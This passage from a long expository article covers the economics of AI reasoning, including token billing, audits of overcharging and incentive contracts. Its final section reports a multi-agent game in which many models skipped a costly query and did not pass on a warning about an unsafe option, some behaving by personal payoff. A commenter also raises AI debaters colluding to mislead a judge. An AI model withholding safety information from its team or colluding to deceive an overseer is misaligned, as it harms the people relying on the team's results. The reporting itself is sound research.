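The third stage resembles Russell and Wefald's rule, but the controller judges in words instead of calculating an expected value. The controller's own calls count towards the budget, so if it uses $c$ calls and its workers use $w$, the remaining budget falls by $c+w$.

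The researchers compared this design with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call after reading the whole history. The tests covered competition proofs, visual puzzles, long reasoning problems and the reconstruction of computer programs. Each agent could use 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 for the programs. The table gives the controller's advantage in percentage points.

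| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Visual puzzles | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Long reasoning problems | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Program reconstruction | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

The controller scored higher in all twelve comparisons, though some differences are too small to mean much by themselves. With a small budget, its overhead could outweigh its benefits. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls per program, the controller scored 56.6% and the simpler agent scored 62.7%.

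These scores do not show that the controller is more efficient, because the simpler agent often stopped early. On program reconstruction with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the controller used nearly all of them. The extra 7.8 points took at least 850 more calls per program, or more than 100 per point. A buyer has to decide whether the gain justifies the extra calls. Calls also vary in length, so counting them does not measure the difference in tokens or time.

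Dahal and colleagues also separate finding a correct answer from submitting it:

$$P(\text{submit a correct answer})=P(\text{find one})\times P(\text{submit it, given that one was found})$$

More attempts may help an agent that seldom finds a correct answer, but if it finds one and submits something else, the money is better spent on checking. On the proofs, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers rated their confidence in their own work, they rated a correct proof above a wrong one only 55% of the time, close to chance. The controller's assessments ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. But on chess problems the controller did worse than the simpler agent. A first look at those runs suggests that extra checking led it to abandon answers that were already right.

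### Training a model to choose when to think

A controller adds work to every run. A developer can instead train the model to decide whether to think and for how long. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a bonus for short correct answers and made the bonus depend on the problem's difficulty.

They first had a reference model attempt each problem several times, and recorded its success rate and the average number of tokens it used, $\tau$. They multiplied the success rate by 0.9 to get $\alpha$. If the new model then thinks for $T$ tokens and answers correctly, it keeps this share of the bonus:

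$$\lambda=e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

A correct answer without any thinking gets the whole bonus, and a wrong answer gets none. A correct answer with a chain of thought of average length gets 41% of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves, and 91% on one that it solves a tenth of the time. The model therefore has a much stronger incentive to be brief on easy problems than on hard ones.

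After training, the model reasoned before answering on about 20% of the easiest problems in one mathematics test and more than 70% of the hardest. On problems from a 2024 competition, the share it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while it used 27.9% fewer tokens. It reasoned on every competition problem, so the saving came entirely from shorter reasoning.

Some of the gain probably came from extra mathematics training rather than the bonus. An earlier model with the same starting point, trained on the same problems, solved 58% of the competition problems with even fewer tokens. When Shim and colleagues applied their method to a model with 7 billion parameters, it used more tokens on competition problems than before. That increase may still be appropriate, since a good budget sometimes includes more thinking.

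Wen and colleagues offer evidence that deciding when to stop is a separate skill from solving problems. Average accuracy was 7.6 points higher with their trained 4-billion-parameter controller than with an untrained 552-billion-parameter model in the same role. The controller also worked with a reasoning model that was not used in its training, halving that model's output and raising its accuracy by 2.9 points.

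### When the reasoner can act

Acting can take less effort than thinking. Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and move falling shapes to fill rows, in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*. They called an action pragmatic if its main purpose was to bring the player closer to a physical goal, such as getting a shape into place, and epistemic if its main purpose was to make the player's thinking faster, easier or more reliable.

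Tetris players turned shapes far more often than they needed to. They could turn a shape by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as a tenth of a second, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the same turn took about a second. Players sometimes turned a shape before all of it had appeared, which revealed the hidden part up to 0.3 seconds sooner. They did this most often when the visible part could belong to more than one shape, so they were probably turning it to find out which one it was.

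Some players also moved a shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to check that they had the right column. They did this more often when the shape had a long way to fall, which is when a mistake is most likely and there is more time to check.

One action can serve both purposes. Rotating a shape, for example, may help the player recognize it and also bring it closer to its final position. Kirsh and Maglio therefore suggest giving each action two values, one for its physical result and one for the information it provides. They warn that the second value depends on what the player is thinking at that moment. A player who has already recognized the shape learns little from rotating it.

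An AI agent's actions can also both provide information and have practical effects. Running a program's tests shows whether a repair worked, but it may also change files. A search can answer a question while revealing to an outside company what the city is worried about. In Tetris, by contrast, rotating a piece has a predictable effect, and the player can usually undo it. Kirsh and Maglio say this predictability makes the strategy worthwhile.

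The cost of an agent's action should therefore include its side effects. Suppose the first report on the bridge was "cracked", which puts the chance of a crack at 0.5. The agent proposes sending a loaded lorry across while the sensors record. If this test were always right, the city would have to close the bridge in only half of cases, so the test would be worth $1 million.

But the lorry might also bring down a cracked bridge, a risk that a budget counting only tokens would leave out. A collapse would cost $30 million, instead of the $2 million for closing the bridge. If a cracked bridge has a one in fifty chance of collapsing under the lorry, this risk adds 0.5 × 0.02 × $28 million = $280,000 to the expected cost of the test, which is still worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten, it adds $1.4 million, and the city should refuse the test.

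### Two kinds of value in active inference

Some researchers combine the two payoffs in a single formula. In active inference, a theory of how living things and machines choose what to do, an agent picks the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) shows that a plan's quality then has an extrinsic part, which measures how well the plan meets the agent's goals, and an epistemic part, also called "intrinsic" value, which measures how much the agent expects to learn.

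*Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* gives the value of a plan $\pi$ in this form:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{extrinsic value}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Here $o$ is what the agent will observe, $s$ is the hidden state of the world, and $Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs. The term $P(o)$ represents the agent's goals and is high for outcomes the agent prefers. The quantity $D$ measures how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

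Adding the two parts determines how much information is worth relative to goals. Replacing a plan's outcome with one that has twice the $P(o)$ raises the plan's value by ln 2, or about 0.69. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds raises it by the same amount.

This differs from the value of a computation, which counts information only if it improves a decision. Like an accuracy score, the formula favours a second pass over the bridge records after a report of "cracked", even though the result cannot change the city's decision. An agent that followed the formula might therefore use part of its reasoning budget on information that the city cannot use.

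One objection is that the theory does not justify the epistemic part. Active inference starts from the claim that agents minimize free energy, a measure of how badly their beliefs fit what they observe. Supporters often say that planning agents must therefore minimize expected free energy and so seek information. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) argues that the natural extension of free energy to future events is a different quantity. Such an extension should keep two mathematical properties of free energy, which *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues expected free energy lacks. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed" to make agents seek information. If so, the designer has chosen to reward curiosity, and a buyer can ask for less of it.

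Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, suggest that such intrinsic values can also represent the cost of processing information. A developer who interprets them this way would count them as part of the cost of reasoning.

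## Paying a provider for reasoning the buyer cannot see

A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a buyer pays for, but the buyer usually can't see most of them. The large companies that sell access to reasoning models report the length of the full chain of thought but don't show it. The buyer has to trust them about how much reasoning the model did and which model did it.

### How providers charge for hidden reasoning

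In its guide for developers, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains that customers can't see its models' reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. Leaving aside discounts for repeated input, OpenAI calculates the charge as

$$\text{charge}=\frac{\text{input tokens}}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\text{input rate}+\frac{\text{output tokens}}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\text{output rate}$$

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for an earlier model, shows a short question that led to 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. At Astra's prices, the bill would be just under five cents:

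| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 75 | $8 | $0.0006 |
| Hidden reasoning | 1,024 | $40 | $0.0410 |
| Rest of the output | 162 | $40 | $0.0065 |
| Total | 1,261 | | $0.0480 |

Hidden reasoning makes up 85% of this bill, and the formula does not account for its quality. If the model had reasoned for ten times as long and got the answer wrong, the buyer would have paid nearly nine times as much.

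A buyer can pay for reasoning and get no answer. Customers can cap the number of output tokens, but if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, OpenAI charges for the reasoning anyway. It advises new customers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens, which would cost $1 at Astra's price.

Its competitor Anthropic charges in much the same way. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for that model. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, customers can see a summary of the model's thinking or none of it, but they pay for all of it. On some models, the thinking also stays in the conversation, and Anthropic charges for it again as input to later answers. Customers can choose an "effort" level, but this is only a rough guide to how long the model will think.

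Paying for reasoning the buyer cannot see creates a moral hazard, the temptation to supply less effort or quality when the payer cannot observe it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* distinguishes "quantity inflation", in which a provider inflates the token count, from "quality downgrade", in which it quietly uses a cheaper model or tool.

For a large decision, a switch to a weaker model is a much more serious risk than an inflated token count. If the analysis of the city's bridge takes two million tokens, it costs $80 at Astra's output price, and overstating the count by 30% adds $24. But if the provider substitutes a model that is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the value of the analysis falls from $1.34 million to $880,000. Inflated counts matter more to a company that asks millions of small questions.

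### Reporting more tokens than the model used

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, model the provider's profit on an answer as

$$U=r(\tilde{t})-c_{\text{gen}}(t)-c_{\pi}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the list of tokens the model generated and $\tilde{t}$ is the list the provider reports. The buyer pays $r(\tilde{t})$. The provider spends $c_{\text{gen}}(t)$ to generate the answer and $c_{\pi}(t)$ on any computation needed to misreport the tokens. The payment depends on the reported tokens, while the cost of generation depends on the tokens actually generated. Suppose a provider charges $40 per million tokens and spends $10 per million to generate them. It makes a profit of 3 cents on a 1,000-token answer. If it can report 1,100 tokens at no extra cost, the profit rises to 3.4 cents, or 13% more.

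A provider can report more tokens than the model generated without changing the text the customer sees, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. In an example from the paper, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider reports it as four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus".

Competition can make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could cut its price per token by 20% and report 25% more tokens than it used. It would earn as much per answer as an honest rival while appearing cheaper.

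One remedy is to make providers publish the probability that the model gave to each token, so that customers can challenge an implausible list of tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible list is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But to overcharge, a provider needs only a plausible list that is longer than the real one. In their experiments with a small Llama model, a simple method let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model was free to use unlikely tokens, and by at most 0.28% under the strictest limit they tried on such tokens.

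One recommendation is to charge by the character instead of the token. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it, so the provider gains nothing by misreporting the tokens. Among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, provably only those that depend on the characters alone remove the incentive to misreport. If a token averages four characters, a price of $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The provider keeps the same average margin but earns less on text that takes more tokens per character.

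This works only for text that the buyer can see, because nobody outside the company can count the characters of hidden reasoning, which was 85% of the sample bill. Charging by the character also still lets a provider profit by making its model write more than it needs to. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial services from the outside and found signs of this in seven. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal services in trials on open models. But the paper counts any undisclosed step that lengthens answers, including one meant to improve them, so the seven providers were not necessarily trying to overcharge.

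### Substituting a cheaper model

A provider that reports every token honestly can still save money by using a worse model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare organization that pays for the most advanced model available to summarize medical notes. The provider could send some of the notes to a cheaper model. The buyer would probably attribute a bad summary to chance, because even good models sometimes write poor ones.

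Some resellers appear to do something like this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and examined three closely. Of the 24 model connections they tested, 11 failed a check meant to identify a model from its responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, but only about 37% through the three resellers.

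The results show that a buyer can pay for a named model and get much worse answers than that model normally gives. They don't show whether companies such as Google or OpenAI substitute models on their own services. The check can also be wrong, and a failure doesn't prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

### Paying for answers that pass a test

Saig and colleagues propose paying for results, so the buyer doesn't need to see the reasoning or count its tokens. Before the work begins, the buyer announces a test and a price for each possible score. The provider then decides which model to use.

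Suppose good reasoning costs the provider 2 per answer and passes the buyer's test 90% of the time, while cheap reasoning costs 1 and passes 50% of the time. The buyer pays a bonus $b$ for each answer that passes and nothing for one that fails. The provider's average profit is $0.9b-2$ from good reasoning and $0.5b-1$ from cheap reasoning. Good reasoning is at least as profitable if

$$0.9b-2\ge 0.5b-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\ge\frac{2-1}{0.9-0.5}=2.5$$

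With a bonus of 2.5, the buyer pays an average of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 per answer for good reasoning. The provider then earns 0.25 from either kind of reasoning, and a slightly higher bonus would make good reasoning more profitable. The buyer pays this extra 0.25 because it cannot watch the work. A buyer content with cheap reasoning could offer a bonus of 2 and pay an average of 1. Buying good reasoning this way is therefore worthwhile only if the buyer values it at least 1.25 more than cheap reasoning.

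The smallest bonus is the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rates, as long as it also covers the provider's costs. It rises quickly if the test is worse at telling good reasoning from cheap reasoning:

| Cheap reasoning passes | Smallest bonus | Buyer's average payment | Provider's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.22 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 3.33 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
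| 70% | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 10.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| 85% | 20.00 | 18.00 | 16.00 |

Once cheap reasoning passes only 45% of the time, improving the test further doesn't reduce the bonus the buyer must pay, because the provider would refuse a bonus that didn't cover its costs. If cheap and costlier reasoning pass equally often, no bonus is large enough to make the provider use the costlier kind.

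Saig and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated contracts for three sizes of a code-writing model. The contract that would make a provider use the largest model cost more for a set of easy programming problems than for a harder set, because the smaller models came closer to matching the largest one on the easy set.

Buyers often don't know what reasoning costs the provider. Saig and colleagues proved that a buyer who knows only an upper limit on the difference in cost can safely use that limit in the formula. If the buyer in the example knows only that good reasoning costs at most 1.5 more, the bonus should be 1.5/0.4 = 3.75. In their coding examples, not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15%. For conversations that a language model scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic fee for most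 and a higher fee for the best. These figures come from past test scores and estimated energy costs, not from contracts with real providers.

A buyer can also make the test stronger by judging answers in pairs and paying only if both pass. If the results are independent, two well-reasoned answers both pass 81% of the time and two cheaply reasoned ones 25%. A bonus of about 4.94 per pair just covers the provider's cost of 4 on average, and the provider loses money if it uses cheap reasoning for either answer. The buyer pays an average of 2 per answer instead of 2.25. However, an honest provider gets nothing for about a fifth of the pairs, and a small company might not accept that risk.

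### When the test measures the wrong thing

Suppose the city pays a bonus $b$ for every bridge report that an official finds thorough. A polished but shallow report might cost the provider 1.2 and pass 95% of the time. It would then earn the provider $0.8+0.05b$ more than good reasoning, so a larger bonus would only strengthen the incentive to write shallow reports.

Random paint inspections are a better test. If the city inspects one bridge in twenty, it can pay a bonus of 50 for each inspected verdict that proves correct and still pay an average of 2.25 per bridge. The scheme fails if the provider can guess which bridges the city will inspect, because it can then reason well only about those.

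Even an accurate test can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a bonus for accurate published forecasts of bank runs would reward the provider for influencing depositors to make its forecasts come true. A buyer that marks the answers itself may also be tempted to fail good ones to save money. The two sides therefore need a test that neither can change afterwards, such as a fixed program or an independent inspector's review.

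The published prices of the leading model companies don't work like this. OpenAI charges by the token for text, by the minute for live voice conversations and by the call for web searches, whether or not the answer is right. Customers pay three times the standard rate for the fastest service, and 30% less on some models if they can wait up to two hours.

A buyer who pays by the token can use the prospect of future business in place of the bonus, by dropping a provider whose answer fails the test. With the costs and pass rates above, cheap reasoning saves the provider 1 today but makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose the contract. Good reasoning is at least as profitable if the contract's future profits are worth at least 2.5, the same as the bonus. An honest provider also fails one test in ten, so the buyer does better to judge a provider on many answers than to leave after one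 failure.

### Auditing the bill

Buyers who pay by the token also need a way to check the count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a statistical test for an independent auditor who has access to the provider's model. The auditor sends the provider a series of ordinary questions. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate the average number of tokens the model would use to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. The difference, $E_i$, averages zero if the provider is honest.

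The auditor combines the differences into a running score that starts at 1:

$$M_i=M_{i-1}\,(1+\lambda E_i)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. The auditor flags the provider if the score ever exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of a false accusation. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. In the researchers' experiments with a Llama model, $\lambda$ was 0.07. If the provider added exactly three tokens to every answer and the estimates were perfect, each answer would multiply the score by 1.21, and the score would pass 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, passing 20 would take 45 answers.

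An honest provider's score does not tend to rise. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a theorem about martingales limits the chance that the score will ever reach the threshold. The risk of a false accusation therefore stays below 5% however long the audit runs. The researchers also proved that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the test eventually catches any provider that consistently overstates its counts, whatever method it uses.

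In simulations with small open models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each model. An auditor could also apply it to token lists that customers saved before the provider knew about the audit.

A company with a secret model may refuse to give an auditor the necessary access. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already lets authorities demand the source code of some high-risk systems. The auditor also has to know the text that the tokens spell out, so they can't use the test to check reasoning that the provider hides.

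In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models to estimate the length of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, using examples that included the full reasoning. In one comparison, the estimate was within 33% of the true length about 64% of the time, compared with less than 50% for simpler methods. If the model used 1,024 hidden tokens, any estimate from about 690 to 1,360 would count as correct, so the method can't show that a single bill is 20% too high. Adding up many bills helps if the errors cancel out. The method also relies on the provider to supply genuine examples of its models' reasoning.

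In May 2026, *Token Inflation* reported that several audits of token counts were unreliable when the provider was dishonest. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* suggests supplementing audits with secure logs and with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that can certify what program they ran. These could let a provider prove which model it used without revealing how the model works, but only if the provider agreed to install them.

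## Paying many contributors for arguments and corrections

Many conclusions have several contributors, which makes it harder for a buyer to decide how much to pay each one. Suppose one analyst notices that the bridge's readings jump on cold nights, another later discovers that a technician swapped two sensor labels, and each discovery is useless without the other. If either one were missing, the city would lose the full $1.34 million that the analysis is worth, so paying each analyst for that loss would cost $2.68 million. Paying each analyst for the value their discovery added when they made it would give the first nothing and the second the full $1.34 million.

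Arguments are also hard to sell. Buyers can't judge an argument without hearing it, and once they've heard it, they don't need to pay for it. After an engineer explains to one city why cold nights matter, every other city can use the explanation for free. Its value may not be clear for years if nobody strips the paint before then.

Hanson (1993), an economist, pointed out that ordinary prizes suit accomplishments that one identifiable person or group can achieve, such as the first human-powered flight. But often a patron knows only which question matters, for example how far sea levels will rise. Hanson proposed that the patron subsidize a market in bets on the answer. Researchers who learn something trade on it and share the subsidy through their profits, so the patron doesn't have to work out who contributed what. Researchers can also sell their bets once others find their results convincing,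 without waiting for the final answer. Hanson acknowledged that the law generally forbade such trading.

### Betting on what a judge will conclude

Paul Christiano described another use of bets in *Of arguments and wagers* (2020), which he wrote in 2014. In his example, Alice and Bob are experts who disagree, and both want to convince Judy, who knows less and has less time. Judy asks them to bet on what she will believe after hearing their arguments. If either refuses, she can treat the matter as settled without listening.

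Suppose Alice stakes 200 to win 100 on yes, and Bob stakes 200 to win 100 on no. Each bet makes sense only for someone with at least a two-thirds chance of winning, and they can't both have that. Judy takes both bets:

| Judy's conclusion | Alice | Bob | Judy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +100 | −200 | +100 |
| No | −200 | +100 | +100 |

Judy earns 100 either way, which pays for her time without giving her a reason to favour anyone. In general, if a winning bet returns a total of $S$, and Alice and Bob will stake fractions $a$ and $b$ of that total, Judy's profit is

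$$(a+b-1)\,S$$

Here $S$ is 300 and both fractions are two thirds. If Alice and Bob would each stake only 60%, Judy would have to raise $S$ to 500 to earn the same 100. She keeps raising the stakes until the profit covers her time or the two sides will bet only at nearly the same odds. In the second case, she uses those odds as her estimate and skips the argument. The stakes have to be large enough to matter, because either side might be willing to lose a few cents for a chance to persuade her.

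Judy can save much more time by applying the procedure to parts of the argument. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob disagree about the number of trees in North America. If Alice lies about the total for the United States, Bob can offer a different figure, and they can bet on that. They can then split the question into trees east and west of the Mississippi, and keep splitting until they disagree about a single hill, which Judy can easily check. Judy must interpret each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob says an algorithm is "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that he meant it in a technical sense.

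Judy can give Alice and Bob "attention points" to bet instead of money, each worth perhaps a minute of her time. To limit the role of luck, Christiano suggests capping each person's stake on any one of $N$ similar claims at about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total pool. With 100 claims and a pool of ten hours, each claim could carry a stake of one hour. The threat of checking would then apply to 100 hours of argument, although Judy had set aside only ten.

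The commenter cousin_it objected that the odds would depend on which side was richer and could tolerate more risk. Christiano replied that this doesn't matter if at least one side will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. Otherwise, Judy has to risk some of her own time by giving them a budget of minutes to bet. cousin_it also worried that on questions with more than two answers, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, especially if they were AI systems. Christiano conceded that the scheme needs at least one expert to argue for the truth, and that he was counting on some experts wanting to do so because it is the truth.

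Another commenter, lionhearted, would hesitate to offer odds of 80 to 1 even when 99% sure, because an opponent's willingness to accept them would suggest that lionhearted had made a mistake. The bet breaks even at 98.8% confidence, so a small loss of confidence would make it unprofitable on average. Careful experts might therefore refuse bets they would probably win.

The scheme allocates Judy's attention better than it pays for corrections. If Bob corrects an error and Alice won't bet against him, Judy accepts the correction and Bob earns nothing, so his only reason to speak up is that he cares what Judy thinks. If Judy is easy to fool, the scheme also rewards whoever is best at fooling her, because the bets are on what she concludes.

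### Why prediction markets don't pay for explanations

An ordinary prediction market settles bets by what happens instead of what a judge believes. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if an inspection finds a crack in a bridge. An engineer with good evidence of a crack buys contracts until the price reaches 50 cents. If she holds them until the inspection and is right, she makes the same profit whether or not she explains her evidence. Explaining takes time and may help her rivals find the next crack before she does. She gains from persuading other traders only if she wants to sell before the inspection, and then she can profit from a persuasive explanation even if it is wrong.

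Markets also pay little for confirming what most traders already believe. If a contract on a mathematical conjecture costs 98 cents, someone who proves the conjecture can earn only 2 cents per contract, however much others learn from the proof. Traders are unlikely to fund separate markets on smaller questions they want answered, such as whether a sensor is loose, because, as *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* notes, whoever subsidizes a market creates a benefit for everyone else.

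### Refusing reports without reasons

Explanations are especially useful when people's evidence overlaps. Suppose each of two engineers has found evidence that would raise the chance of a crack from 0.1 to 0.5. If their evidence is independent, the combined chance is 0.9. If both relied on the same sensor, it is still 0.5. The city can't tell from their estimates alone whether the chance is 0.9 or 0.5.

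Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, model each expert's evidence as a sum of small pieces, some of which other experts also have. A written rationale reveals the pieces, so later experts can avoid counting them twice. The model measures evidence in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. If any two experts share half of their evidence, the model gives these expected totals, where 1 is the evidence of a single expert:

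| Number of experts | Beliefs only | With rationales, if new evidence runs out quickly | With rationales, if it runs out slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Even when rationales don't raise the final total, the group gets there with fewer experts.

The payment scheme has four steps:

1. Experts arrive one at a time and read all the earlier reports.
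2. Each states a probability and may also write a rationale, which costs effort.
3. A supervisor reads the report and announces an updated probability.
4. When the outcome is known, the buyer pays the supervisor for accuracy and each expert for improving the supervisor's forecast.

If the supervisor's probability for what actually happened went from $p_{\text{before}}$ to $p_{\text{after}}$, the expert receives

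$$a\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $a$ sets the size of the payments. This is a logarithmic score, so an expert whom the supervisor believes does best by stating an honest probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this payment alone will not produce any rationales. A trusting supervisor copies the expert's number with or without a rationale, so writing one is wasted effort. They propose that the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring every report that lacks a rationale. If $a$ is large enough to compensate for the effort, there is then an equilibrium in which every expert writes a rationale and everyone reports honestly, and nobody can gain by being the only one to deviate.

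In the bridge example, an analysis that is right 90% of the time improves the expected log score by about 0.146. If a rationale costs $500 to write, $a$ must be at least about $3,420 to cover that cost on average. An expert who raised the chance of a crack from 0.1 to 0.5 would then receive about $5,500 if there was a crack and owe about $2,000 if there wasn't. But an expert who had already found that the girder looked sound would expect to earn only about $230, less than the cost of writing the rationale, and might prefer to say nothing.

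The equilibrium also guarantees less about rationales than about probabilities. An expert earns the same amount for any rationale that fits the stated probability. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts according to the supervisor's later scores, because only a true rationale lets later experts combine the evidence properly.

The mathematics assumes that everyone starts with the same probability, that evidence follows a bell curve, and that every pair of experts overlaps equally. The supervisor must also keep the promise to ignore unexplained reports, even obviously useful ones. A language model might do this more easily than a person, and it wouldn't need to be paid. For questions without a checkable answer, the researchers propose ending the process at random and treating the last recorded belief as the truth. They have not tested the scheme on people or models.

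### Crediting a theory for earlier data

A "time travel market" would pay for a good explanation even if it arrived after everyone had accepted the facts it explains. The contributor writes the explanation as a program that makes predictions, and the market calculates what the program would have earned if it had been trading from the start. Simpler programs start with more money, which makes it harder to profit from an explanation invented to fit the data.

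Suppose a program of $n$ bits starts with $2^{-n}$ dollars and bets on ten past events, each of which the market priced at 50 cents. A program that bet everything on the right outcome each time would multiply its money by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A four-bit program that used a rule to predict all ten outcomes would end with $64. A program that just listed the outcomes would need at least ten bits, so it would end with at most $1.

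Spam is a serious problem for this design because someone who finds one profitable theory can submit hundreds of slightly different versions and collect a reward for each. Competition might help, since the first person to find the theory could claim all the versions. But the market would still need a way to cap the total, and nobody has worked one out. Paying only for predictions made after submission would stop the spam, but it would also remove the credit for explaining old data. Proofs are also hard to reward, because someone could submit a very short program that always bets on a conjecture and claim the reward long before anyone proved it.

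### A reasoner built from traders

Traders can also correct the beliefs of a single reasoner. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would know every digit of π, but a real one may not have worked out the 87,653rd. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such a reasoner's beliefs as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50%.

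The traders are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims such as "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. About one such claim in ten is true, so a program that sells one share in each earns an average of 40 cents per share, and can do so forever. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trading program that runs reasonably fast and limits its possible losses can earn unlimited profits. The reasoner must therefore learn to price these claims at about 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

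"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm whose beliefs no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that these beliefs become logically consistent in the long run and often reflect patterns well before a proof is available. The algorithm also comes to give its future beliefs more weight than its present ones, as someone who is still thinking about a problem should.

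Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't select which questions to reason about. It is still relevant to paying contributors because it shows that profits from corrections can be enough to keep a reasoner's beliefs coherent. But the traders only move prices, so the market provides no explanation of why a conjecture is priced at 90 cents.

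### Effort within a team of AI agents

A company that runs a team of agents faces the same problem when one agent has to spend effort on information that helps another. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a two-agent game. Each agent must choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, the other agent loses 0.10 for the query and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 on a question of its own. It can then post a warning.

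If both agents query, pass on what they learn and choose well, the game's score is 0.55. If both keep to their own questions, it is 0.35. The table gives results for seven of the eighteen models and for an agent that acted at random:

| Model | Queried | Passed on the information | Team succeeded | Replies in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 100% |
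| OLMo3.1-32B | 59% | 53% | 27% | 97% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% | 44% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 44% | 20% | 69% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11% | 11% | 1% | 53% |
| Random actions | 56% | 6% | 12% | 100% |

Twelve of the eighteen models succeeded less often than random actions. Some failed to follow the format, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model was unwilling to help.

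A second experiment isolated the incentive. Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to team success and a local answer always led to failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share $\alpha$ of it. With a query cost of $k$, querying gains the agent

$$\alpha-0.35-k$$

If a query costs 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should query if its share is above 0.45. The team gains 0.55 from the query regardless of the agent's share.

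Three models changed their behaviour close to the predicted break-even point. Averaged over nine query costs, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.013, Nemotron-3 Ultra by 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.030. Nemotron queried in none of 405 decisions when the share was 0.05 below the break-even point, and in 404 of 405 when it was 0.05 above.

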